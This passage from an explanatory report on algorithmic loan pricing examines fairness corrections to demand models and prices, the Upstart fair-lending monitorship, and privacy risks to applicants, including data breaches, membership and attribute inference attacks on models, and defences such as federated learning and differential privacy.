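Their second case is closer to consumer lending. They used Karlan and Zinman's randomised microcredit offers to learn a rule for personalising interest rates. According to model estimates, the rule would bring in more revenue than the best single rate and increase borrowing among women and low-income customers, while better-off customers would borrow less because their rates would rise. In both cases the poorer group benefited from personalised prices, so a regulator who required equal prices would have harmed it. Equal prices would help a disadvantaged group that has few alternatives, like Group Y in the example.

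### Correcting the demand model or the price

*Learning Fair Demand Models* compares corrections at different stages of price optimisation. In its basic model, a seller faces two groups. Demand in each group is a + bp plus random noise, where p is the price, a is the market size and b, a negative number, is the price sensitivity. The seller estimates b from past sales and sets the most profitable price for each group.

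A common fairness method requires the estimates to be equally accurate for both groups, by equalising the training loss, here the average squared error. Suppose that purchases in Group 1 are noisier. Even a perfect model has a larger error for that group, and no better estimate can remove it. The seller can equalise the errors only by making the model worse for Group 0. Its error is

(estimated b − true b)² × (average of p²) + noise variance.

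Because the first term is squared, overestimating and underestimating price sensitivity by the same amount produce the same error. Both solutions satisfy the fairness rule equally well, but overestimating sensitivity leads the seller to cut the price, which benefits buyers, while underestimating it leads the seller to raise the price, which harms them. This holds even with unlimited data. Standard optimisation software returns one of the two solutions according to its internal settings, so the direction of the price change may be accidental.

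Leaving the choice between the two solutions to chance harms buyers on average. In the loan example, the lender would charge 8.17% if it estimated A's sensitivity correctly, 8.00% if it overestimated it by a fifth, and 8.45% if it underestimated it by a fifth. The researchers prove that if the software is equally likely to pick either solution, expected consumer surplus falls at first as the fairness rule tightens. On the Swedish vaccine data, equalising the loss reduced consumer surplus by between 5% and 9%. Profit stayed within 0.4% of its original level, so a lender that watched only its profits might never notice the harm.

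The researchers then applied fairness rules directly to prices or to access. The seller can impose such a rule at the estimation stage, by distorting the demand model until the most profitable prices satisfy the rule, or at the pricing stage, by keeping the best demand model and restricting the prices. For small corrections, the better stage for buyers depends on three ratios between the groups:

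- τa is the ratio of market sizes, a₀/a₁.
- τb is the ratio of estimated price sensitivities, b₀/b₁.
- τp is the cube root of τa² × (average p² in Group 1)/(average p² in Group 0), using past prices.

If (τp − τb)(τa − τb) is positive, a rule on price gaps leaves buyers better off at the estimation stage, and a rule on access gaps leaves them better off at the pricing stage. If the product is negative, both results reverse. If the groups have equal market sizes and similar past prices, τa and τp both equal 1, so the product is a square and cannot be negative.

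The vaccine survey, with 1,151 people split by income, gives an idea of the costs. The researchers simulated purchases from a fitted demand curve and tested four fairness rules at partial strength (α = 0.4) and full strength (α = 1). The table shows changes relative to having no fairness rule.

| Rule | Stage | Profit, α = 0.4 | Consumer surplus, α = 0.4 | Profit, α = 1 | Consumer surplus, α = 1 |
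|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average prices | Estimation | −0.7% | +11.4% | −0.7% | +6.9% |
| Equal average prices | Pricing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.1% |
| Equal access | Estimation | −10.9% | −42.6% | −6.9% | +11.3% |
| Equal access | Pricing | 0.0% | −0.1% | −0.4% | −0.2% |
| Cap on the highest price | Estimation | −0.7% | +13.1% | −12.5% | +55.8% |
| Cap on the highest price | Pricing | 0.0% | 0.0% | −5.2% | +32.5% |
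| Minimum access for everyone | Estimation | −12.8% | +57.0% | −43.5% | +113.2% |
| Minimum access for everyone | Pricing | −0.1% | +0.4% | −0.9% | +4.3% |

Fairness corrections at the pricing stage cost little and had predictable effects. Corrections at the estimation stage sometimes gave buyers far more surplus, but could also reduce it by over 40%, because distorting the demand model changes everyone's price. The pricing stage therefore looks safer for a lender, and it also lets managers change the strength of the rule without retraining the model.

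The totals don't show transfers between groups. Using the same survey, Kallus and Zhou found that profit-maximising prices were lower for low-income people, so equalising average prices would probably make them pay more. The vaccine costs the same to supply to everyone, whereas lending costs more when borrowers are riskier. A lender that applied these rules to the whole interest rate would make safe borrowers subsidise risky ones. It could avoid this by limiting only the gap in margins and leaving break-even rates alone.

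### What fairness cost in a credit-scoring study

The lowest recent cost estimate comes from *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026), which used 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe. About 15% of the loans defaulted within a year. Alcarva compared logistic regression with gradient boosting and a neural network, and measured accuracy by AUC, the ranking measure that Gillis used. The disparate-impact ratio divides a disadvantaged group's favourable-outcome rate by the comparison group's. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign.

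| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After reweighing | 0.011 lower than without it | 0.85 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the scores, and adjusts the scoring model to make those predictions less accurate. It raised the ratio above 0.80, and the scoring model was still more accurate than the logistic regression. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume.

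The study measures credit scoring rather than pricing, so the small loss in accuracy may not carry over to interest rates. AUC depends only on the ranking of applicants, so it misses calibration errors that distort interest rates. The disparate-impact ratio compares approval rates, so it would stay the same if the lender doubled the interest rate of everyone it approved. Reweighing is a particular concern because it works by changing the default rates that the model learns. The lender could then correct the predicted probabilities separately for each group, but that would bring back much of the gap between groups.

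### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with smaller gaps between groups. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that one almost always exists, because many different models can reach the same accuracy. Suppose two approval models each assess the same 50 women and 50 men and misjudge 20 of them. Both approve 4 people who then default. One refuses 12 women and 4 men who would have repaid, and the other refuses 8 of each. Developers who compare models only on accuracy have no reason to prefer the second, even though it spreads wrongful refusals more evenly.

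The lender searches through ordinary model development, training many candidate models with different attributes, ways of filling in missing data and technical settings. It discards those that are too inaccurate and compares the rest on the gap between groups. Black and colleagues argue that lenders should have a legal duty to do this, since a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the money to do it. They acknowledge that a large improvement is not guaranteed. A very accurate model leaves few errors to redistribute, and nobody knows in advance which change will help most. US rules on whether lenders must search have changed since 2025.

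Critics object that a lender could search forever for a fairer model, because the next one might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) give a rule for when to stop in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. The lender states the cost of training one more model, c, and how much it values a one-point reduction in the gap, b. It should stop when the expected reduction from another model falls below c/b. If a model costs $2,000 and the lender values each point at $100,000, the threshold is 0.02 points.

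The lender does not know the expected improvement from another model, so Hays and colleagues devised an algorithm that calculates an upper limit on it after each new model. The limit is correct with high probability and accounts for the error from measuring each gap on a finite sample. Once it falls below the threshold, the lender can stop training models and show the calculation to a court or regulator. On public credit and housing data, about 60 models were enough to reduce the gain from each further model to hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten were enough.

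This guarantee covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a lender could pass the test while ignoring a better source of data. The lender also has to choose which gap to reduce. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, argue that the usual focus on approval rates and interest rates overlooks gaps in how accurately lenders identify creditworthy people. A search that minimised the gap in average rates could leave those gaps in accuracy unchanged.

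### The monitoring of Upstart

The most detailed public account of such a search concerns Upstart, the US platform that uses education data. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that this practice harmed communities of color. Upstart and the two groups appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Upstart's model predicts default and early repayment, and its software converts these predictions into an approval decision and an annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of the loan including fees.

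In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor looked for alternatives to the model if a group's approval rate was below 90% of the comparison group's, or if the gap in average APR exceeded 0.30 standard deviations. Black applicants' approval rate was below the 90% limit. The APR gaps for Black, Hispanic and female applicants were all below the threshold, so price alone would not have triggered a search. The APR threshold is generous, because if APRs had a standard deviation of 6 points, it would allow an average gap of 1.8 points, more than twice the gap that Butler and colleagues found in car loans.

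The monitor's team used optimisation software to try many combinations of Upstart's variables and tuned the model's settings. They rejected alternative models that created new significant gaps for other groups. To decide how much accuracy an alternative could lose, they measured how much the existing model's average error varied across samples of loans. This standard error was 10 points on Upstart's confidential error scale, so they accepted any alternative within 10 points of the existing model.

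| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their yearly rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Both models reduced average APRs for Black borrowers somewhat. Model 4 raised every group's approval rate to at least 90% of the comparison group's, but its error was outside the limit. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis ended. The profit figures are the closest available estimate of what a fairer model would cost a real lender, because they include the lender's rates. But they assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, and the monitor found that the model overestimated default. By these figures, Upstart,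 which earns a fee on each loan, would have gained, while the banks and investors that fund the loans would have lost.

Upstart rejected the 10-point rule. It compares two models on the same samples of loans and adopts a new one only if the difference in accuracy is statistically significant. According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart argued that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy and that the monitor's rule would damage its models too much. The monitor replied that the model that is best on a chosen measure nearly always beats the alternatives on it, so a lender that insists on equal performance will rarely adopt an alternative. According to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, Upstart also offered its own alternative, but the monitor did not verify its benefits.

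Upstart has the better statistical argument. Testing both models on the same loans cancels much of the random variation, so the comparison detects real differences that the monitor's rule would ignore. The monitor's limit also depends on how the lender tests its model, and with the 15 samples that Upstart uses, it would have been about 5 points instead of 10. But a detectable difference may be too small to matter. In one test, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on loans made in early 2019, though this is weaker evidence because the team had used later data to choose the variables. Upstart usually ignores improvements smaller than one point, since updating a model costs money. This supports some tolerance, though far less than the monitor wanted.

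Upstart accepted most of the other recommendations, including the 90% threshold for starting a search. It uses adversarial debiasing only if the ratio falls below 80%, citing cost. Before the monitoring began, it had stopped grouping colleges by average admission test scores.

### Are corrections themselves discrimination?

Critics object that changing prices to help one group is itself disparate treatment. The objection is strongest when the price rule uses the applicant's group, as in the earlier example that lowered Group Y's rates and raised Group X's. Relman Colfax states that using a protected characteristic, or a close proxy for one, in a credit model generally violates US law, with limited exceptions.

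A lender can use protected characteristics in training and leave them out of the finished model, so that two applicants with identical records get the same rate. Lee and colleagues designed their penalty to allow this, noting that EU law bars insurers from using gender to set a price. A lender searching for a less discriminatory alternative can go further by considering only models that have never used race, even in training, and comparing their results across racial groups. Critics can still object that the lender chose the model because of its effect on those groups, though supporters can reply that the original model was one arbitrary choice among many, so nobody was entitled to the rate it produced.

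Kallus and Zhou's results suggest that setting prices without using applicants' group can leave some applicants and the seller worse off. They derived the most profitable prices that give two groups the same average price, with and without using group membership to set them. Without it, the rule adjusts each price according to how likely someone with that record is to belong to each group, so the whole record in effect becomes a proxy. It also raises prices for everyone whose record is typical of the group that used to pay less, including members of the other group. For some records, members of both groups would pay less if the rule used the group directly, and the seller would earn more. The proof assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

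US law has also allowed lenders to create special purpose credit programmes, which can openly favour disadvantaged groups. Upstart proposed one that would offer lower rates based on the applicant's neighbourhood. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it but did not say whether they thought it was a good idea.

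## What can a pricing system expose about the people who apply?

Lenders that correct price gaps between groups usually need data on protected characteristics, which adds to the large amount of personal data they already hold. This data can expose applicants in four ways. A lender, or its model, can infer facts that applicants never disclosed. Thieves can copy the records. Someone who queries the model may be able to tell whose records were used to train it. And anyone who sees a quoted rate can draw conclusions from it about the applicant's finances.

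Thefts have exposed the records of more than 100 million applicants and customers, and at least one large lender relied on borrowers' phone records to collect debts. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on models only in experiments, and nobody seems to have measured how much a real quote reveals about the applicant.

### Facts the applicant never disclosed

A single bank transaction can reveal some private facts, such as a donation to a mosque, but others can be inferred only from combinations of purchases. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Target, an American retailer that drew criticism in 2012 for using customers' shopping histories to predict which of them were pregnant and market baby products to them.

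Suppose 20 of 1,000 loan applicants are pregnant, and a certain mix of purchases appears in the accounts of 8 of them and 10 applicants who are not pregnant. Of the 18 applicants with that mix, 44% are pregnant, compared with 2% of all applicants.

A model that predicts default can use the same pattern even when nobody at the lender is looking for pregnancy. People with that mix of purchases may later miss more payments, perhaps because their income falls during unpaid leave, and a model fitted to repayment records will then give the pattern some weight. If this raises the estimated probability of default from 2% to 4%, each of the 18 pays $138 more a year on the invented loan, including the 10 who are not pregnant.

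Device data are cruder but can still be revealing. In *The Value of Privacy*, a study of applicants to a Chinese online lending platform, Tang uses an applicant's phone brand as a proxy for income.

Datta and colleagues say that a program uses a proxy for a protected fact when the result of some step inside it is strongly associated with that fact and influences the final output. Comparing outcomes between groups can miss this. In one of their examples, a retailer sends baby offers to customers it infers are pregnant, and also to people who are not pregnant but rarely read its advertising. Pregnant and other customers then receive the offers equally often.

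The researchers tested their detection method on four real datasets, one of them in a simulated financial service. The method found proxies still in use after the attributes associated with the protected fact had been deleted. The researchers would allow exceptions for proxies that bear directly on creditworthiness, such as income and expenses. By that standard, a lender could respond to a fall in salary but not to a purchase of prenatal vitamins. There seems to be no public case of a lender raising someone's rate because of an inferred health condition, but an applicant would be unlikely to discover it.

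There is evidence that lenders have used personal data for purposes other than predicting default. *When Privacy Protects but Excludes* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies a large Indian online lender that required access to applicants' call records. The lender used the records to map each borrower's social network so that collection agents could contact relatives, close friends or colleagues if the borrower fell behind. A change in Google's privacy policy ended the lender's access to Android users' call records on 1 January 2019.

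### Stolen applications

On 22 and 23 March 2019, an outsider copied files that the US bank Capital One kept in the cloud on its credit card customers and applicants. The bank found out in July, after an external security researcher reported a flaw in how the bank had configured its systems. According to Capital One, the theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

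Most of the stolen information came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019, so some of it was about 14 years old. It included names, addresses, dates of birth and self-reported incomes. The intruder also took some customers' credit scores, balances and payment histories, fragments of transaction data from 23 days, about 140,000 US Social Security numbers and about 1 million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers.

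The FBI caught the intruder, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon Web Services engineer. According to Capital One, the government believes Thompson neither shared the data nor used it for fraud. CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* reports that a judge sentenced Thompson to time served, supervised release and $40.7 million in restitution, and imposed the same sentence again after an appeals court set it aside.

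The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2020), Capital One's regulator, fined the bank $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving major systems to the cloud. The bank also settled a class action for $190 million, of which the lawyers received $53.2 million in fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Counsel in Capital One Data Breach Suit Awarded $53.2 Million* (2022). Orrick (2022), a law firm, put the class at about 98 million people, so the settlement came to about $1.94 each before fees. The settlement compensates members for out-of-pocket losses they can trace to the breach, which is hard if the thief never used the data.

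More recent thefts have exposed applicants' data through firms and tools connected to the lender. 700Credit runs credit checks for American car dealers, so its files cover people who asked for a car loan and may never have heard of it. The Michigan Attorney General's *Nessel urges consumers to protect their personal information following 700Credit data breach* (2025) reports that the theft affected nearly 6 million people and included their Social Security numbers. According to CarDealershipGuy News' *700Credit races to contain fallout from massive data exposure* (2025), attackers broke into one of the company's more than 200 partner firms. These partners could retrieve a consumer's details by sending 700Credit a reference number, but its software did not check that the number belonged to the partner's own customer. The attackers sent millions of requests and collected the details that 700Credit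 returned.

In May 2026, intruders got into a third-party cloud platform where the lender Heights Finance stored data, and may have exposed the data of more than 730,000 people in Texas alone. The lender's core loan-management systems were unaffected, according to SC Media's *Heights Finance data breach impacts over 700,000 customers* (2026). In October 2026, the online lender Best Egg detected a break-in at its free money-tracking tool. SafeinAI's *Best Egg says a break-in exposed Social Security numbers* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 791,852, including some who had used the tool but never taken a loan from Best Egg.

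None of these thieves needed to know anything about a pricing model. The size of the loss depended on how much data the lender and its suppliers had kept, and for how long.

### Attacks on the model

A model can reveal information about past borrowers even if the lender keeps its files secure, because their records shaped the model's estimates. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a person's record was in its training data. For a model that predicts default, a match reveals that the person once borrowed from that lender, which may be sensitive if the lender specialises in payday loans.

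Suppose the target of an attack defaulted on such a loan and is one of 50 past borrowers, 2 of whom defaulted, whose records the model uses to estimate risk for similar people. The model estimates a 4% probability of default, which gives a break-even rate of 7.71%. Without the target's record, the data would contain 49 borrowers and 1 default, and the rate would be 6.35%. An attacker who could predict both rates would need only one quote to tell whether the data included the target's record. If the group instead had 5,000 borrowers and 200 defaults, removing the target would change the rate by little more than a hundredth of a percentage point.

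Attackers do not know the two figures in advance, so they estimate them. *TabPATE* (2026) reports a three-step attack on a newer kind of model that is already trained and receives private records as examples when it makes a prediction.

1. Assemble many stand-in sets of examples, half with the target's record and half without it.
2. Record the model's output for the target with each set, which gives one range of typical outputs for each half.
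3. Compare the real system's output with both ranges and see which makes it more likely.

The tests covered attackers who saw the predicted probabilities and attackers who saw only the final label, each with and without the ability to add examples. Private records leaked in all four cases, and attackers with more access did better.

How far a membership inference attack beats guessing depends heavily on the model. Shokri and colleagues, who introduced these attacks against machine-learning models in 2017, tested them on models that sorted shoppers into types by their purchases. Half of the test records came from the training data, so random guesses would be right half the time. When the model chose among 100 types, about 94% of the records that the attack flagged were training records. With two types, only about 50% were, no better than chance. The 100-type model had largely memorised its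 training data and did much worse on new shoppers. A model that predicts loan defaults also has only two outcomes, and lenders check it on loans it has not seen, so it is probably closer to the two-type model.

Even a strong attack may identify few individuals reliably. Suppose an attack flags 10% of a lender's past borrowers and 1% of everyone else, making it ten times as likely to flag a past borrower as anyone else. In a list of 10,000 people that includes 100 past borrowers, it would correctly flag 10 of them and wrongly flag 99 people who had never borrowed there.

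Attribute inference means working out an undisclosed fact about a person from a model's output and other known facts. The attacker enters what they know about the person, tries each possible value of the missing attribute, and keeps the value that reproduces the person's real score or rate. If 85% of applicants missed no payment last year, someone who always guesses "none" will be right 85% of the time, so an attack on that attribute has to beat 85%.

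An online quote form gives an outsider much less than these attacks usually require.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What a quote form provides |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference from probabilities | The model's estimate for the target, and similar records for building stand-ins | A rate that combines the estimate with costs and a margin, often the same for a whole risk band |
| Membership inference from decisions alone | Decisions on many slightly altered copies of the target's record | An approval or refusal; the credit report comes from a bureau, so the attacker can alter only typed answers such as income |
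| Membership inference with planted records | The ability to add training data | Almost nothing, since the attacker would have to take out loans and wait for the lender to retrain |
| Attribute inference | The target's rate, most of their other attributes, and the pricing formula or enough quotes to reconstruct it | Quotes for people whose identity details the attacker holds |

Employees, software suppliers and investors who receive scores with each loan have better access than the public. No one seems to have published an attack on a working lender's pricing model, so the risk to real applicants is unmeasured.

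Lenders could also expose customers to attack by sharing synthetic data, artificial records generated to resemble real customers. In *MIA-EPT* (2025), researchers trained models on a synthetic table to predict each column from the others, applied them to a real person's record, and noted the errors. Another model, trained on tables whose sources the researchers knew, turned the errors into a score for how likely the person was to be in the original data. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward and Wang, 2025) compared many such attacks and found that none was best across all datasets and generators. An attacker has to choose one without knowing which will work, so the best published result overstates what a typical attacker would achieve. Combining several attacks was more reliable.

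### What a quoted rate reveals

Anyone who knows a lender's costs can run the break-even formula in reverse. For the invented loan, solving it for the probability of default gives

p = (r − 0.05)/(r + 0.6)

A rate of 10.65% implies a default probability of 0.0565/0.7065, or 8%. A relative who opened the letter could therefore work out that the lender expects 8 in every 100 such borrowers to default.

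This works only if the quoted rate is the break-even rate. If the lender adds a margin of up to 3 points, a rate of 10.65% is consistent with any probability of default from 3.9% to 8%. Price optimisation can make the estimate badly wrong. Applicant B's most profitable rate was 9.35%, which the formula converts to a 6.3% probability of default, although B's true probability is 2%. B's rate instead shows that B is not very sensitive to price, which other sellers might also find useful.

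A rate can also reveal a single missing fact to someone who knows the rest. In the invented logistic formula, default depends on card use, missed payments and income. Suppose a former partner knows that an applicant earns $80,000 and uses 90% of their card limits, but not whether they missed a payment last year. The break-even rate is 7.52% if they did not and 10.61% if they did, so a quote at the break-even rate would reveal which is true. If the lender could be adding an unknown margin of up to 4 points, a quote of 10.61% would fit both possibilities.

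Real pricing models use many attributes, so many different applicants could get the same rate, and outsiders rarely know the formula. US mortgages are a partial exception. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac publish their fee grids, so someone who knows the size of a borrower's deposit could roughly guess their credit score from the rate, though the lender's margin and any upfront points would make the guess less accurate. Explaining a rate to an applicant can reveal more, both to the applicant and to anyone posing as them.

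### What borrowers give up to keep data private

Tang analysed two randomised trials that the Chinese platform ran in 2018. In one, 270,388 people started an application with about 20 questions. For some, the platform removed one of three questions, which asked for their ID on the messaging service QQ, their marital status and their employer's phone number. It removed all three for another group and required a control group to answer them all.

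Removing the QQ question raised the share of applicants who completed the first page by about 3 percentage points, from 48.6%. Removing the employer's number raised the share who completed the whole form by 0.6 points, from 30.8%, and removing the question about marital status made no difference. Removing all three raised completion of the whole form by 1.3 points.

The other trial makes it possible to estimate this reluctance in money. Among applicants already approved for a loan, cutting the fee by 900 RMB raised acceptance by about 5.4 percentage points. By simple proportion, the questions deterred as many people as an extra fee of a little over 200 RMB would. Tang's fuller model accounts for people who get further through the form wanting the loan more. It values the QQ ID and employer contact together at 230 RMB ($33), about 70% of an average day's pay and 8% of what the loan was worth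 to a successful applicant.

Tang tested several other reasons why applicants might have stopped. The groups that faced fewer questions had about the same risk grades and repayment as the others, though they should have included worse borrowers if risky applicants were quitting to hide bad news. People who had answered the QQ question were less likely to abandon the second page, whereas fatigue from a long form should have made them more likely to. The employer question deterred only people with a current job, whose employer the platform could call. Still, roughly two-thirds of applicants abandoned the form whichever questions they saw, so these questions explain only a small part of the dropout.

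The Indian evidence suggests a higher value. After the lender lost access to call records, applications from Android users rose by about 26% relative to those from iPhone users. Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues use this change to estimate that borrowers valued keeping their call records private at 14.3% of a month's income. UCLA Anderson Review's *Privacy Comes at a Cost for Fintech Borrowers*, a summary of the same research, gives 20.8% to 36.3%, so the figure depends heavily on the model. The estimate also covers more than privacy in the ordinary sense, because borrowers no longer had to fear that a collector would ring their relatives.

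Some lenders charge applicants more if they withhold data, but advertise the difference as a discount for sharing it. The British lender Shawbrook cut the APR by one percentage point for customers who shared bank-account data (Finextra, *Shawbrook offers lending discount for consumers sharing open banking data*). *Preferences for Privacy in Internet Lending* (Dang) studies a Hong Kong lender that offered lower rates in exchange for extra personal data. *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing* (Nam) finds that applicants to a German online lender were approved more often and got lower rates if they shared payment data.

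Withholding bank data can become more expensive as more people share it. Suppose again that applicants with a 2% and an 8% probability of default have identical credit files, so they all pay 8.42% if nobody shares. If nearly all of the safer half share, their rate falls to 6.33%, and the lender charges everyone else close to 10.65%. A safe applicant who values privacy then pays about $430 a year more than an equally safe one who shares. Nam's results only partly fit this. People who shared did default less, but applicants with low credit scores were the most willing to share, perhaps because they had the most to gain.

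Two other lenders did not raise rates when they had less data. On the Chinese platform, applicants who faced fewer questions paid the same as the control group, but most loans already cost the legal maximum of 36% a year, which left little room for a surcharge. In India, interest rates barely moved, and the lender instead cut its approval rate for Android applicants by 16 to 18 percentage points. Younger, poorer and first-time borrowers lost the most, along with members of disadvantaged castes and tribes. Applicants it refused after the change were about 2 percentage points less likely to have obtained any formal credit four years later.

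## How can applicants' data be protected, and does that hinder checks for discrimination?

No single method protects applicants' data from every kind of exposure. Lenders can collect less data, limit what staff and software may do with it, train models without pooling records, compute on data in a form nobody can read, or add random noise to what a model learns.

| Defence | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
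|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Leaves less for thieves to copy | Inferences from whatever the lender keeps |
| Limits on use | Stop the lender reusing data, for example to chase debts | Theft, and lenders that ignore the limits |
| Federated learning | Lets lenders train a shared model without exchanging records | Leaks through the model and its updates |
| Secure computation | Lets several parties calculate a result without seeing each other's data | Whatever the result itself reveals |
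| Differential privacy | Limits what a result reveals about any one past borrower | Theft of the raw records, and inferences about a new applicant |

Protecting applicants' data hinders checks for discrimination. A lender that does not know its borrowers' race has to estimate it before comparing prices, and the estimates can make a price gap look much smaller or larger than it is. Adding noise to protect the data also distorts prices most in small groups. Outsiders can test prices without giving the lender the sensitive data, but these tests need a trusted third party, cooperative applicants or many more borrowers.

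### Legal limits on collection and use

Deleting old files is the simplest defence. If Capital One had deleted its old applications, the intruder would have found much less to copy. But a US lender must keep consumer applications for 25 months, partly so that regulators can check how it treated applicants. It also needs several years of repayment records to train a default model.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data minimisation, which means that a lender may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. The UK kept largely the same rules after leaving the EU. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. Firms may process special category data only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data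 revealing such characteristics indirectly also count, so a bank statement that shows donations to a mosque may qualify.

The EU's new consumer credit directive sets more specific limits on the data lenders may use. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Consumer credits* (2023), lenders must base creditworthiness checks on information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. They may not treat social networks as an external source. The directive itself also excludes special categories of personal data from the check, a firmer rule than the summary suggests. These rules apply from 20 November 2026, but not to mortgages or loans above €100,000. Because they govern the check on whether someone can repay, a lender might argue that they do not cover data used only to set a margin, though the GDPR would still apply to those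 data.

US law sets different rules for different types of data. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender may obtain a credit report only for a permitted purpose, such as deciding on credit the consumer has applied for. The act also generally bars lenders from using medical information to judge eligibility.

The main US limits on bank-account data are in doubt. In October 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an open-banking rule that required banks to share a customer's account data at the customer's request. Lenders and other recipients could collect, use and keep only what they reasonably needed for the product the customer had asked for. Banks sued, and in 2025 the CFPB decided to rewrite the rule. That October a federal court in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing the rule until the rewrite is finished, so its limits on reuse have no force while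 the order stands.

### Training and computing without sharing records

Several small lenders could together train a better model for predicting loan defaults than any of them could alone, but exchanging customer files would expose customers' data and might break data-protection law. Federated learning lets lenders train a shared model without exchanging those files.

1. A coordinator sends each lender the same starting model.
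2. Each lender adjusts the model using its own records.
3. The lenders send back their adjustments and keep the records.
4. The coordinator averages the adjustments, and the process repeats.

The adjustments can themselves reveal information about individual borrowers, so lenders may need to add noise to them. *FSL-BDP* (Amed, Sen and Banerjee, 2026) tests two kinds of noise on data from the lending platforms LendingClub and Bondora and from the US Small Business Administration. Its model predicts both whether and when a borrower will default, and the timing matters for the price of an instalment loan.

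Classical differential privacy gives a worst-case guarantee for every record. A Bayesian version adjusts the noise to the kind of data the lender expects to see. The classical version worked better when the model was trained in one place. Spreading the training across lenders improved the Bayesian version by 7.0% and the classical version by 1.4%, and the Bayesian version then nearly matched a model without noise. However, the Bayesian guarantee depends on the distribution of the data, so it offers less assurance to a borrower with an unusual record.

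Secure computation hides data even from the parties that calculate with them. One method, secret sharing, might split an income of $67,000 into 412,000 and −345,000 and send one number to each of two computers. Neither number alone reveals the income. Each computer adds up its numbers for all applicants, and the two totals add up to the applicants' combined income. More elaborate versions can train or run a model. The final result is exact, so a model trained this way is as exposed to membership inference as one trained normally.

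### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what a computation reveals. Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the standard definition. A randomised computation M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

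Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The term δ allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails, and is zero in the example below.

For a simple count, the Laplace mechanism meets the definition by adding random noise in proportion to Δf/ε, where Δf is the most that one record can change the answer. In the earlier group of 50 past borrowers, two defaulted, including the attacker's target. Changing the target's record can change the number of defaults by at most one, so Δf is 1. Suppose ε = 1 and the attacker guesses that the target defaulted whenever the noisy count exceeds 1.5. The attacker makes this guess 70% of the time if the target did default and 30% of the time if not. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.3, within the limit of e¹, or about 2.7.

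An attacker who starts with even odds can become only so confident, whatever else they know.

| ε | Highest certainty an attacker can reach | Typical error in the default rate, 50 borrowers | Typical error, 5,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 28 percentage points | 0.28 points |
| 1 | 73% | 2.8 points | 0.03 points |
| 4 | 98% | 0.7 points | 0.01 points |

With ε = 1, the error hardly affects the large group. In the small group, a typical upward error raises the estimated probability of default from 4% to 6.8% and the break-even rate on the invented loan from 7.71% to 9.76%.

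The tree-based models that lenders favour are hard to protect this way. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that a model made of many trees must divide its total ε among them. With 300 trees and ε = 1, each tree gets 1/300, so each needs 300 times as much noise as a single tree would. Trees trained on separate sets of borrowers can instead each use the full ε. Gradient boosting cannot easily do this, because noise in one tree affects all the trees that follow.

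### What private pricing costs

Demand models can also leak personal data. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Dynamic Personalized Pricing with Demand Learning*, describe an attacker who asks for quotes just before and just after someone else's purchase. If the seller updates its model after every sale, a small change in the attacker's quote may reveal what the other person did. Their system adds noise to the fitted demand model and to summary statistics of past customers' data. It sets each price using only these noisy results and the current customer's true data, so the price still reflects that customer's real attributes. The system refits the model only when the accumulated information has roughly doubled, because every refit uses up some of the privacy allowance.

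Adding noise to each customer's data instead would lose the seller far more revenue. When calculating the average income of 10,000 people, adding noise to each income causes roughly 100 times as much error as adding noise to the average. In a simulated market with a million customers, ε = 1 and prices from 0 to 1, the researchers' method lost 0.00056 of revenue per customer compared with a seller who knows true demand. Adding noise to each customer's data lost 0.0095, 17 times as much, while pricing without privacy protection lost 0.00006.

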